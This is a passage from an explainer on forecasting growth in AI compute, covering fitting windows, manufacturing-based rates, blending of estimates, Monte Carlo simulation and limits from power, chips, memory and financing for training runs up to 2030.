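It isn't clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence that it has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown wasn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

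### Choosing the window

Published growth rates for AI hardware cover different periods, and some of them describe the stock rather than additions.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's total computing power | since 2019 | 2.3x | 28x |
| New capacity, all makers | since 2022 | 3.3x | 119x |
| New capacity, all makers | 2023 only | about 6x | about 1,300x |
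| New capacity, all makers | since 2024 | 2.5x | 39x |

The first row, an earlier Epoch AI estimate, is closer to the latest figure than the January estimate is. This is partly a coincidence, because the earlier estimate averages the 2023 surge with the slower years before it.

A standard error doesn't help much in choosing between windows. In the January data, a line through the 14 quarters from Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 has a slope of 3.9x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.5x to 4.3x. A line through the last seven of those quarters has a slope of 2.7x, with an interval of 2.5x to 3.0x. The intervals don't overlap, although the shorter window is part of the longer one. Halving the number of quarters would have almost tripled the standard error if the scatter around the line had stayed the same, but the scatter fell by more than two-thirds because the shorter window covers a single period of fairly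 steady growth.

Forecasters can often detect this problem by checking which points lie above the line and which lie below it. If the scatter is random, the two should alternate irregularly. In the 14-quarter fit, sales are below the line from mid-2022 to early 2023, above it for the next eight quarters, and below it again in mid-2025. Long runs like these suggest that one straight line is the wrong model. They also make the standard error too small, because the formula treats each quarter as independent evidence.

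Incomplete quarters at either end of a series can also distort the growth estimate. In the January data, the last quarter of 2025 was incomplete because Nvidia's latest accounts went only to October 26. Including it and another partial quarter at the start of 2022 lowers the slope of the 14-quarter line from 3.9x to 3.4x, because the weeks missing from the end of 2025 look like a collapse in sales.

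The series also includes only Nvidia and Google before 2024, so the addition of other companies that year looks like growth. In Epoch AI's own data, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, though Epoch AI marks part of the Amazon figure as more speculative. It nevertheless judged that leaving out the other companies had little effect, on the grounds that they made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. For Nvidia and Google alone, the slope over the 14 quarters is 3.6x instead of 3.9x, a difference of almost 1.5x over four years.

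Trends fitted to short windows are risky because performance per dollar grows unevenly as one chip generation replaces another. Epoch AI estimates that the performance an average dollar buys has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. By the end of 2025, Blackwells were 79% of spending in Epoch AI's quarterly figures, and average performance per dollar rose only about 2% from the third quarter to the fourth, a pace of about 10% a year. Projecting from that quarter would leave out gains from the next generation, while projecting from the months when Blackwell was replacing Hopper would treat a one-time jump as a lasting trend. A window should therefore run at least from the arrival of one generation to the arrival of the next. The 2.5x figure covers the arrival of Blackwell but doesn't yet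 include sales of Rubin.

### Allowing for another break

The trend in new capacity has changed pace twice since 2022, so a four-year forecast should allow for it to change again.

The simplest method is to add a yearly error as large as the variation in yearly growth seen so far. Combined sales by Nvidia and Google grew 5.9x in the year to the last quarter of 2023, 2.9x in the following year and 3.1x in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The logarithms of these factors have a standard deviation of about 0.4, three times the 0.127 that the January interval implies. Using 0.127 for σ₁ and 0.4 for σ₂ gives a 90% range of 26x to 580x over four years. That range includes 39x, but three observations are little evidence. The upper end also assumes that another year like 2023 is fairly likely.

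A forecast can account for possible changes in the growth rate by mixing several growth regimes. Suppose new capacity grows 2.5x a year, but each year there is a 10% chance that spending stops growing for good. After that, new capacity would still grow 1.49x a year because of better chips. There is then a 66% chance that fast growth lasts all four years, for a total of 39x. If spending stops growing at the very start, the total is only 5x, and if it stops later, the total is 8x, 14x or 23x. The mean is 30x. The yearly chance that spending stops growing is a judgment, and raising it from 10% to 30% lowers the median from 39x to 8x. A fuller version would also include a regime of faster growth, for example one in which AI companies' revenue pays for another surge.

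The growth rate can also decline gradually. The forecaster can split an annual rate of 2.5x into 1.49x from better chips and 1.68x from spending, then shrink the logarithm of the spending factor by a quarter each year. Spending then grows by 68%, 47%, 34% and 24% over four years, and new capacity grows 20x, about half as much as at a constant rate. A gradual slowdown is plausible for spending because each further doubling is harder to finance, but the speed of the decline is again a guess.

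An S-curve starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The usual form is the logistic curve,

N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

where N starts at 1, K is the ceiling and e^r is the early growth factor. With early growth of 2.5x, a ceiling of 100x gives growth of 2.46x in the first year, and a ceiling of 1,000x gives 2.50x. Measurement error would hide that difference completely. After six years the totals are 71x and 196x. Early data can't reveal the ceiling, so a forecaster who lets a computer fit K to a few years of sales will get an almost arbitrary answer. S-curves are much safer for a share, since its ceiling can't be above 100%. Epoch AI used one to estimate how quickly Nvidia's H200 replaced the H100, anchored it to six public data points and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, to get a range. For the compute stock, the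 ceiling has to come from separate evidence about limits such as electricity and money.

### Building a rate from spending

One way to estimate compute growth without a long record of total compute is to multiply growth in spending by growth in compute per dollar. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the big cloud companies' capital spending was growing 70% a year and that chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying these gives 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2x a year, and Epoch AI gave a rough range of 2x to 3x. With the later figure of 1.49x for performance per dollar, the result is 2.5x, the same as the October trend. This estimate and the October trend aren't fully independent, since both use the same chip sales data, but the spending figure comes from the companies' own accounts.

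Spending growth and improvement per dollar are easy to confuse when a spending forecast changes. In November 2026, the newsletter article *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) summarised a revision that SemiAnalysis made only 11 days after its previous update. The forecast of spending on AI chips fell by 19% for 2027, to $627 billion, and by 41% for 2029, to $796 billion, while the estimates for 2026 hardly changed. Implied spending growth between 2027 and 2029 fell from 32% a year to 13%. But according to 456X Semi-AI, most of the cut reflects lower prices, and the projected area of silicon fell much less. A forecaster who put the lower spending growth into the formula but kept the old rate of improvement per dollar would mistake cheaper chips for less compute.

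The same caution applies to a single company, whose computing power can grow faster or slower than its spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending was growing 3x a year. For companies that rent most of their compute, growth in computing power equals growth in spending divided by growth in the rental price. If the price per unit of computing power falls in line with the 1.49x improvement in chips, 4x growth in spending buys 6x as much compute. Epoch AI reported that prices per GPU-hour rose by 30% in early 2026. If the price per unit of computing power rises by that much, the same growth in spending buys only 3.1x as much.

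### Dean's rate from chips and factories

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 starts from manufacturing. The first factor is computation per unit of chip area, which Dean expected to grow 1.35x a year. Dean based this rate on a comparison of the H100 with the planned Rubin chip, which Dean expected to be six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. About 2.4x of that gain comes from using more silicon in each chip. The remaining factor of 2.5 over three years equals about 1.35x a year.

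Dean leaves out the extra silicon because the second factor, the total area of AI chips produced, already counts it. Dean expected that area to grow 1.65x a year, limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and by the production of high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected manufacturers to expand both about 2x a year, then divided that rate by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives annual growth of about 2.2x in the world's stock of AI compute, which Dean rounds to 2.25x.

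The third factor applies only to the leading AI company. Dean expected its share of the world's compute to grow 1.5x a year through 2027, so its own compute would grow 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4x a year. This rate can't last long, because by Dean's forecast the company's share would already be about 20% by the end of 2027.

Dean's method, unlike a fit to past sales, can include a slowdown before it shows up in sales. AI chips used at most 3% of the most relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023, so Dean did not expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028. Dean expected the shortage to then cut annual growth in production from 1.65x to about 1.25x, and annual growth in the world's stock to about 1.7x. A forecast from the end of 2025 to the end of 2029 would have two years at each rate and give 14x, compared with 25x if the first rate continued. The 14x figure depends on Dean's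 estimate of when wafers run short.

Dean's rate for the world, published in April 2025, has so far been closer to the October 2026 estimate than the January 2026 trend was. Over four years, Dean's 2.25x a year gives 26x growth, compared with 39x for the October rate and 119x for the January trend. The closer match may be partly luck, because errors in the separate factors can cancel. Dean also gives each factor as a single number, so the method as published produces no interval.

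### Blending two rates

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, needed a growth rate for total AI compute to estimate how many future models would exceed legal thresholds. They combined two estimates. The first was 6.3x a year, the growth in total training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023. They assumed that compute for running models had grown at the same pace. The second was Dean's 3.4x, which they gave three times as much weight because of the detailed analysis behind it. The weighted average was (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1x, to which they added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

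The model's 90% range is 4.1 ± 1.645 × 0.5, or about 3.3x to 4.9x. One of the two sources, 6.3x, is more than four standard deviations above the median, so the model assigns growth that fast a probability of less than one in 100,000, even though that source has a quarter of the weight. The other source, 3.4x, is the figure Kumar and Manning trusted most, but it is barely inside the range, and about 92% of the model's probability is above it.

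Averaging the two rates before adding noise understates the uncertainty, because the sources disagree by almost a factor of two and the noise is much smaller than that disagreement. If a simulation instead used 3.4x in three-quarters of its runs and 6.3x in the rest, the standard deviation of the growth factor would be 1.26, two and a half times as large as under the averaging method, even with no noise around either figure.

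| Method | Yearly growth | Four-year growth |
|---|---|---|
| Blend, median | 4.1x | 283x |
| Blend, 90% range with a constant rate | 3.3x to 4.9x | 119x to 576x |
| Sampling, three runs in four | 3.4x | 134x |
| Sampling, one run in four | 6.3x | 1,575x |

Neither source supports the blended median of 283x, which is twice what one implies and less than a fifth of what the other implies. Sampling from both keeps the two possibilities separate, and a forecaster can put a spread around each. The width of that spread depends partly on how often each simulation draws a growth rate. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the range over four years is about fivefold if each simulation keeps one rate, but only a little over twofold if it draws a new rate every year.

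The blend also combines different quantities. Kumar and Manning describe Dean's 1.5x as growth in the share of the world's stock that goes to AI workloads. In Dean's forecast it is growth in the leading company's share, and without it the forecast is 2.25x for the whole world instead of 3.4x. Using 2.25x with the same weights lowers the blend from 4.1x to 3.3x, which reduces growth over four years by about 60%. One could defend 3.4x because leading companies train most of the largest models, but then it describes those companies and not all AI compute. The paper also swaps Dean's two manufacturing factors, attributing 1.35x to the number of chips and 1.65x to their efficiency. The swap doesn't change the product, but it would mislead anyone updating one factor with new evidence.

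### Power for the largest training runs

The same arithmetic works for electricity. Epoch AI and EPRI, a US research organisation for the electricity industry, forecast how much power the largest training run will draw in 2030. Their calculation is

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

Epoch AI forecast that the power needed for a training run would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year, and 2.2x is also the historical rate. It expected training compute to keep growing 4x to 5x a year and the energy efficiency of leading chips to keep improving by about 40% a year. Longer runs also need less power because they spread the same computation over more time. Run length had grown 26% to 50% a year, but the forecast assumes only 10% to 20% because many runs already lasted more than 100 days and developers want results sooner than that. The midpoints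 of these ranges give power growth of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8x a year.

The largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The spread is fourfold because the range of growth rates compounds over five years, and (2.9 / 2.2)⁵ ≈ 4. If the rate varied independently from year to year within the same range, the spread would be less than twofold.

The inputs also depend on each other. If runs stop getting longer, developers can either buy hardware faster, which raises power growth, or accept slower growth in compute. If they accept slower growth, power might keep growing 2.2x a year while compute grows 2.2 × 1.4 × 1.15 ≈ 3.5x, below the assumed 4x to 5x. A simulation that draws growth in compute and growth in run length independently misses this dependence. Epoch AI addressed it by extending the historical power trend and presenting the result alongside the forecast built from separate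 inputs.

Recent data centers fit the range. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Dividing by 1.4 for energy efficiency gives power growth of about 2.3x a year. Growth would slow with the next known record. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest site in November 2026. Computing capacity would then grow about 2.2x a year and power only about 1.6x. Another company may build something larger before then, and developers can spread one training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has done.

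## Combining the inputs and applying limits

A forecaster with a range for each input needs to combine them into one distribution for the result. Multiplying all the unfavourable ends together, and then all the favourable ones, gives a range that is far too wide. For the seven inputs in the example below, that range is 1.8 × 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP. If the inputs are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of being worse than its unfavourable end, all seven will be that bad about once in ten million cases.

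Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by trying many combinations, with the likelier values coming up more often. The steps are:

1. Write the result as a formula of the inputs.
2. Give each input a distribution, and decide which inputs tend to move together.
3. Draw one value of every input at random.
4. Put the values into the formula, apply any limits and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times.
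6. Sort the results and read off the percentiles. With 10,000 results, the 1,000th is the 10th percentile and the 5,000th is the median.

For a training run, the money formula, with FLOP/s per dollar split into speed and price, is

compute = (cluster cost / price per chip) × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

One draw might have a $100 billion cluster and a price of $56,000 per chip, which gives 1.8 million chips. If each chip is rated at 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation for 120 days, the cluster performs 1.0 × 10^29 FLOP.

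Random drawing adds its own error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. In this example, the median from 1,000 draws would typically be off by about 7%, and the median from 10,000 draws by about 2%. Both errors are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, which more draws don't reduce.

### The largest training run at the start of 2030

Most of the ranges in this example come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Speed and price start from the H100's values in July 2023, when models trained on it began to appear, and grow for six and a half years. The ends of the cost range are Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2030. Epoch AI describes these as plausible extremes but gives them no probabilities, so treating them as the 10th and 90th percentiles is an assumption of this example.

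| Input | 80% interval | Median | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster cost | $30 billion to $1 trillion | $173 billion | 1.37 |
| H100 speed | 0.99 to 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.40 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.27 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | 35% | 0.43 |
| H100 price, with its share of server and network | $24,000 to $48,000 | $33,900 | 0.27 |
| Growth in speed over 6.5 years | 1.3x to 1.6x a year | 10.8x in total | 0.53 |
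| Growth in price over 6.5 years | 1.0x to 1.2x a year | 1.8x in total | 0.46 |
| Duration | 100 to 270 days | 164 days | 0.39 |

The formula only multiplies and divides, so if the inputs are independent and lognormal, a pocket calculator can replace the simulation. The medians multiply or divide just as the inputs do, and the variances of the logarithms add:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

The two growth rates stay constant within each draw, so their yearly log standard deviations count 6.5 times. The calculation is then:

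- $173 billion / ($33,900 × 1.81) ≈ 2.8 million chips
- 1.40 × 10^15 × 10.8 ≈ 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s per chip
- 2.8 million × 1.5 × 10^16 × 0.35 × 164 days ≈ 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP
- σ = √(1.37² + 0.27² + 0.43² + 0.27² + 0.53² + 0.46² + 0.39²) ≈ 1.69

The 80% interval extends by a factor of e^(1.282 × 1.69) ≈ 8.7 on either side of the median, from 2.4 × 10^28 to 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP. Even the low end is almost 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The mean is about four times the median because a few enormous runs raise it.

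Cluster cost contributes about two-thirds of the variance, so the width of the forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster interprets Epoch AI's scenarios. If the forecaster treated $30 billion and $1 trillion as the ends of a 90% interval, the factor on either side of the median would fall from 8.7 to 6.4.

The shortcut stops working once the formula includes a sum, a difference or a cap. For example, the lognormal for duration gives a 10% chance of a run longer than 270 days. Epoch AI gives economic reasons against runs longer than about nine months, and estimated that the trend in run length would reach that limit around 2027. A simulation can replace any longer draw with 270 days. Capping duration changes the result little here, but limits on chips and power can change it a lot.

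### Inputs that move together

The calculation above treats the inputs as independent, so chip prices are as likely to grow slowly in a spending boom as in a slump. Epoch AI notes that investment probably affects its other inputs and that its model leaves this out. If the logarithms of two inputs have correlation ρ, the variance of the result rises by 2ρσ₁σ₂ when the inputs push the result in the same direction and falls by that amount when they push it in opposite directions.

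A boom would probably raise chip prices, so extra money would buy fewer chips than it would at unchanged prices. For example, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, mainly because of AI. A correlation of 0.5 between cluster cost and growth in chip prices lowers the variance by 2 × 0.5 × 1.37 × 0.46 ≈ 0.63, from 2.84 to 2.21. This reduces the factor on either side of the median from 8.7 to about 6.7.

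A boom could also lead to more spending on chip research. A correlation of 0.5 between cluster cost and growth in chip speed raises the factor to about 11, because large budgets then tend to coincide with fast chips. With both correlations in the model, the factor is 9.0, close to its value with neither. A forecaster who includes only one correlation could therefore be less accurate than one who ignores both.

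Speed and utilisation both depend on number precision. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's rated speed but not the speed of the network between chips, so the chip usually delivers a smaller share of the higher rating. Epoch AI says its starting point could represent 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation or 8-bit at 25%, which both come to about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Drawing speed and utilisation independently can pair 16-bit speed with 20% utilisation or 8-bit speed with 60%, which give results that differ sixfold. A correlation of −0.5 between speed and utilisation lowers the factor for the whole forecast only slightly, from 8.7 to 8.3. Mixing up the two precisions is a bigger risk. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, puts the largest runs of 2024 at possibly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about twice that in 8-bit.

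To include correlations in a simulation, the forecaster can use a Gaussian copula. The computer draws a set of bell-curve variables with the chosen correlations, converts each one to a percentile, and looks up that percentile in the input's own distribution. The inputs then move together but keep their original ranges. Epoch AI used this method in 2024 in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a study of how large training runs could become. It set the correlations by judgment and gave a one-sentence reason for each. It chose 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in data center power, because a company that invests heavily in chips will also pay for electricity. It chose −0.7 between improvement in chips and the length of runs, because developers have less reason to keep a run short when better hardware is slow to arrive. The second correlation would lower the factor in the worked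 example from 8.7 to 7.8.

### The smallest limit sets the result

Money can't buy chips that no factory has made or run them without electricity. The largest possible run is therefore the smallest of the amounts that the separate resources allow:

compute = min(money limit, chip limit, power limit, data limit)

The worked example covers only the money limit. If each H100 needs about 1,450 watts and energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the median run would draw about 5 GW. A run at the 90th percentile would draw 43 GW if utilisation and duration stayed at their medians.

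If the most power any developer can get for a single run is 16 GW, the top of the range that Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for 2030, the result is capped at about 6.8 × 10^29 FLOP. About a quarter of the draws hit this cap, and the 90th percentile falls from 1.8 × 10^30 to the cap. The median doesn't change, because it is already below the cap.

An uncertain limit lowers the median as well. If two independent lognormal limits have the same median and a log standard deviation of 1.5, the median of the smaller one is about 0.44 times that shared median. The smaller limit exceeds a given level only if both limits do. For both to exceed it half the time, each must have a √0.5 ≈ 71% chance of doing so. That level is 0.545 standard deviations below the shared median on the log scale, which gives a ratio of e^(−0.545 × 1.5) ≈ 0.44. The ratio falls to 0.29 with three such limits and 0.22 with four.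 A forecaster who uses the lowest of the median limits will therefore overestimate the median result.

Correlation between the limits weakens this effect. At a correlation of 0.5, the median of the smaller limit is 0.55 times the median of either one, instead of 0.44. Perfectly correlated limits with equal medians and spreads produce no reduction. Part of the correlation comes from inputs that several limits share. Duration affects the money, chip and power limits, so each simulated future needs a single value for it. If it were drawn separately for each limit, the same run could last 100 days under one limit and 250 under another.

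Alternatives raise the median. If a developer can use either of two independent power sources, the forecast uses the larger, whose median is 2.3 times that of either source alone. Epoch AI's 2024 model takes both a minimum and a maximum. It limits a run spread over several sites to the smaller of what their power and their network connections allow. Because the developer can also choose a single large campus, the model then takes the larger of the multi-site and single-campus results.

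The smallest limit also determines the growth rate. To generate text, chips have to do arithmetic and move data in and out of memory, and the slower of the two limits output. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for arithmetic was growing 3.4x a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1x, with bandwidth the main bottleneck at the time. If bandwidth allowed half as much output as arithmetic, it would catch up in a little under four years at these rates, and growth in output would then drop from 4.1x to 3.4x a year, with no sign of the change in earlier output data.

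### The limits Epoch AI estimated in 2024

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* is still the most detailed public estimate of these limits. It gives an 80% interval for the largest training run that each of four resources would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run, 80% interval (FLOP) | Geometric midpoint (FLOP) | Resource available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 to 45 GW for one run |
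| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^29 | 20 to 400 million H100e |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^30 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^31 | nine months at most |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would limit training first, followed by chips.

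The power estimate starts from 40 GW of US data center capacity in 2024, which would grow to about 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year. Other computing would use about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company could get 33% of this and use 80% of its share for one training run, which gives the run about 8 GW. Subtracting the power for other computing makes the estimate very sensitive to the growth rate. At 10% a year, only 11 GW would be left for AI, and at 20%, 59 GW would be left.

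The data interval is wide because compute rises with the square of the amount of data. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word). Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens per parameter, so D tokens support a run of 6 × D × D/20 = 0.3D² FLOP. A fiftyfold range in tokens therefore becomes a range of more than 2,000-fold in compute. Most of the uncertainty about tokens comes from images and video, because the study's estimates range from 2 to 290 tokens per image or second of video.

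The interval leaves out data that AI systems generate themselves, which could raise the limit. It also leaves out sparse models, which activate only some of their parameters at each step. Epoch AI noted that such models could use up the data with a tenth of the compute or less.

Latency sets a limit because some steps of training can't run in parallel. Training processes text in batches, and each batch has to finish before the next can start. In one of Epoch AI's calculations, each batch has 60 million tokens and each layer takes at least 120 microseconds per batch. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers and need about 230 million batches. Each batch would take about 0.11 seconds, so the whole run would last roughly nine months. That run would use 6 × 10^31 FLOP, about 300 times the median in the worked example, so latency is unlikely to matter by 2030.

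The headline estimate of 2 × 10^29 equals the midpoint of the power limit, which is the lowest of the four. If the limits were independent lognormals with the intervals in the table, the median of the smallest would be 1.0 × 10^29, and a run of 2 × 10^29 would have about a one-in-three chance of being feasible. Power would be the binding limit in about 59% of draws, chips in 23% and data in most of the rest. If the limits were perfectly correlated, the median would be 2 × 10^29. Epoch AI's correlations are moderate, so the headline estimate looks somewhat high given its intervals. However, Epoch AI describes its estimates as conservative, and it assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting.

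The study also describes what a determined developer could do. Its chip and power limits allow one training run to use about 26% of AI capacity. Epoch AI later estimated in *AI in 2030* that an actual run used about 2.5%. If that share stayed the same, the largest run would be about a tenth of the size the chip and power limits allow.

The match between the 2024 headline and the worked example's median of 2.1 × 10^29 isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI derived its middle cost scenario from the past trend in training compute, and the 2024 study's headline is also on that trend. Epoch AI also cut the top scenario from $2 trillion to $1 trillion after checking how much power all the training runs together would need. The money limit in the worked example therefore already includes some of the power limit, so applying a separate power limit counts part of it twice.

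### Power since 2024

Data centers have grown faster than the study's central path, which implies about 53 GW of US capacity in 2026. In an interview summarised in *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026), the head of SemiAnalysis put current capacity at 75 GW, with about 20 GW more coming online during the year. The two figures may measure capacity differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the middle of the 2024 power range was too low.

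The top of the range has become harder to defend. According to the 2024 study, builders could put up gas and solar plants in under two years, not counting permits, and a large expansion seemed possible within three to five years of a decision. According to Spencer and Singh, transformers take two to three years to deliver and gas turbines can now take around five, so a turbine ordered today might not arrive until after 2030. In many places, the wait for a grid connection can be five to ten years.

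Some developers plan to generate power on site instead. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas plants may supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable, these sites need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand, and they compete for the same scarce turbines.

The IEA expects data centers worldwide to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and says bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, notes that the previous year's projection for 2030 was 945, so a year of rising investment hardly changed it. The new projection equals an average draw of 108 GW. The 43 GW run from the worked example would use 40% of that while it lasted, and the 5 GW run would use less than 5%. Power therefore seriously constrains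 the upper part of the distribution but has little effect near the median.

The IEA's projection implies much slower growth in computing than the trend in chip sales does. The IEA projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, which would support about 16 times as much computing if efficiency improves 1.4x a year. But if sales of new computing power keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will be about 43 times larger after only four years. Some of the gap probably comes from measurement. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the stock of chips roughly tripled, which should have about doubled the power they need. Some chips sold that year weren't yet running, and others went into data centers that the IEA doesn't count as AI-focused. The rest of the gap is a disagreement about the next few years, so a forecaster who takes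 the chip limit from one source and the power limit from the other should expect power to be the tighter limit in most draws.

### Chips and memory

The 2024 study predicted that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit chip production, and that the supply of silicon wafers would have little effect before 2030. The prediction about packaging and memory has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from March 2026, both limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not.

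Memory has since become the tighter of the two. The leading AI chips of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes each, and Spencer and Singh expect more than 1,000 gigabytes by 2027. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory inventories fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

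A forecast for 2027 needs a memory limit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once if they all used frontier models. For 2030, the memory limit is much looser because manufacturers have time to build more factories.

The longer-term limit may be the machines that make the chips. In Kandek's summary, Patel argues that the bottleneck is chip manufacturing, particularly the extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools made by the Dutch company ASML, rather than power or data centers. The introduction to the interview, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, however, lists power as a bottleneck alongside logic chips and memory. Patel's argument fits Dean's forecast that wafers will run short from 2028 better than it fits the 2024 study. Scientific American's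 *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that customers were still asking for more.

Total supply is nevertheless ahead of the study's central estimate. If annual additions keep growing 2.5x from 13.3 million H100e in 2025, total sales will reach about 860 million by the start of 2030. The study's 26% share of that is about 220 million H100e, which is about twice its median of 100 million but well inside its range. The median run in the worked example needs about 30 million. Chips would probably limit a run of that size only if production slowed sharply or the developer couldn't get a reasonable share.

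### Money

The 2024 study did not address whether anyone would pay for such runs. It estimated that the hardware for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long.

The big cloud companies' spending in the first quarter of 2026 was within 1% of Epoch AI's projection, but the way they fund it is changing. Spencer and Singh report that planned capital spending of $715 billion in 2026 will use almost all of the companies' operating cash flow. AI companies had already issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025.

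Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a construction programme that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, and Google covers part of the risk.

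Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. The evidence supports this for deals of tens of billions of dollars, but the median cluster in the worked example costs 3.5 times as much as this whole programme. This financing method also depends on the suppliers' credit. Broadcom and its partners want to use it to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. If each gigawatt cost as much as the first and Broadcom backed the same share, its guarantees would total about $600 billion, less whatever the labs had repaid by then.

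The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has replaced compute as the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and McKinsey's projection of 156 GW of demand by 2030, which together imply close to $7 trillion of investment. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that rely on borrowing. Both views can be right, because a lab backed by Google or Broadcom can borrow on terms that a smaller company can't get.

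Forecasts of total spending differ widely. Spencer and Singh estimate that data centers will need $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $715 billion planned for 2026 leaves an average of about $800 billion a year for 2027 to 2030, which would be little growth, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same spending. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. One reason is that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, while the capacity costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. In the same interview, the host mentions more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade and asks whether so much borrowing could cause a sovereign debt crisis.

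A $1 trillion cluster would take a quarter of all the investment in the IEA's estimate and up to a tenth of that in the larger estimate. A forecaster who accepts the IEA's figure should lower the top of the cost range, perhaps to $300 billion. That would reduce the median training run from 2.1 × 10^29 to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP and the 90th percentile from 1.8 × 10^30 to about 6 × 10^29.

A shortage of money would also affect the other limits. Epoch AI points out that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production further would require dramatic economic changes. If lenders withdrew, orders for memory factories, lithography tools and gas turbines would fall, and the supply of chips and power in 2030 would be lower than today's plans suggest. A simulation that draws the money limit independently of the other limits would therefore underestimate the probability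 that all of them are low together.

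## Adding algorithmic progress and converting compute to capability

Forecasting capability from physical compute takes two steps. The forecaster first estimates algorithmic progress, or how fast developers' methods improve, and then estimates what AI systems will be able to do with the resulting effective compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from under 2x to over 5x per year, and forecasters disagree even about how to approach the second step.

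### Measuring better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If a training run of 10^24 FLOP reaches the performance that took 10^25 FLOP two years earlier, compute efficiency has improved 10x, or √10 ≈ 3.2x a year.

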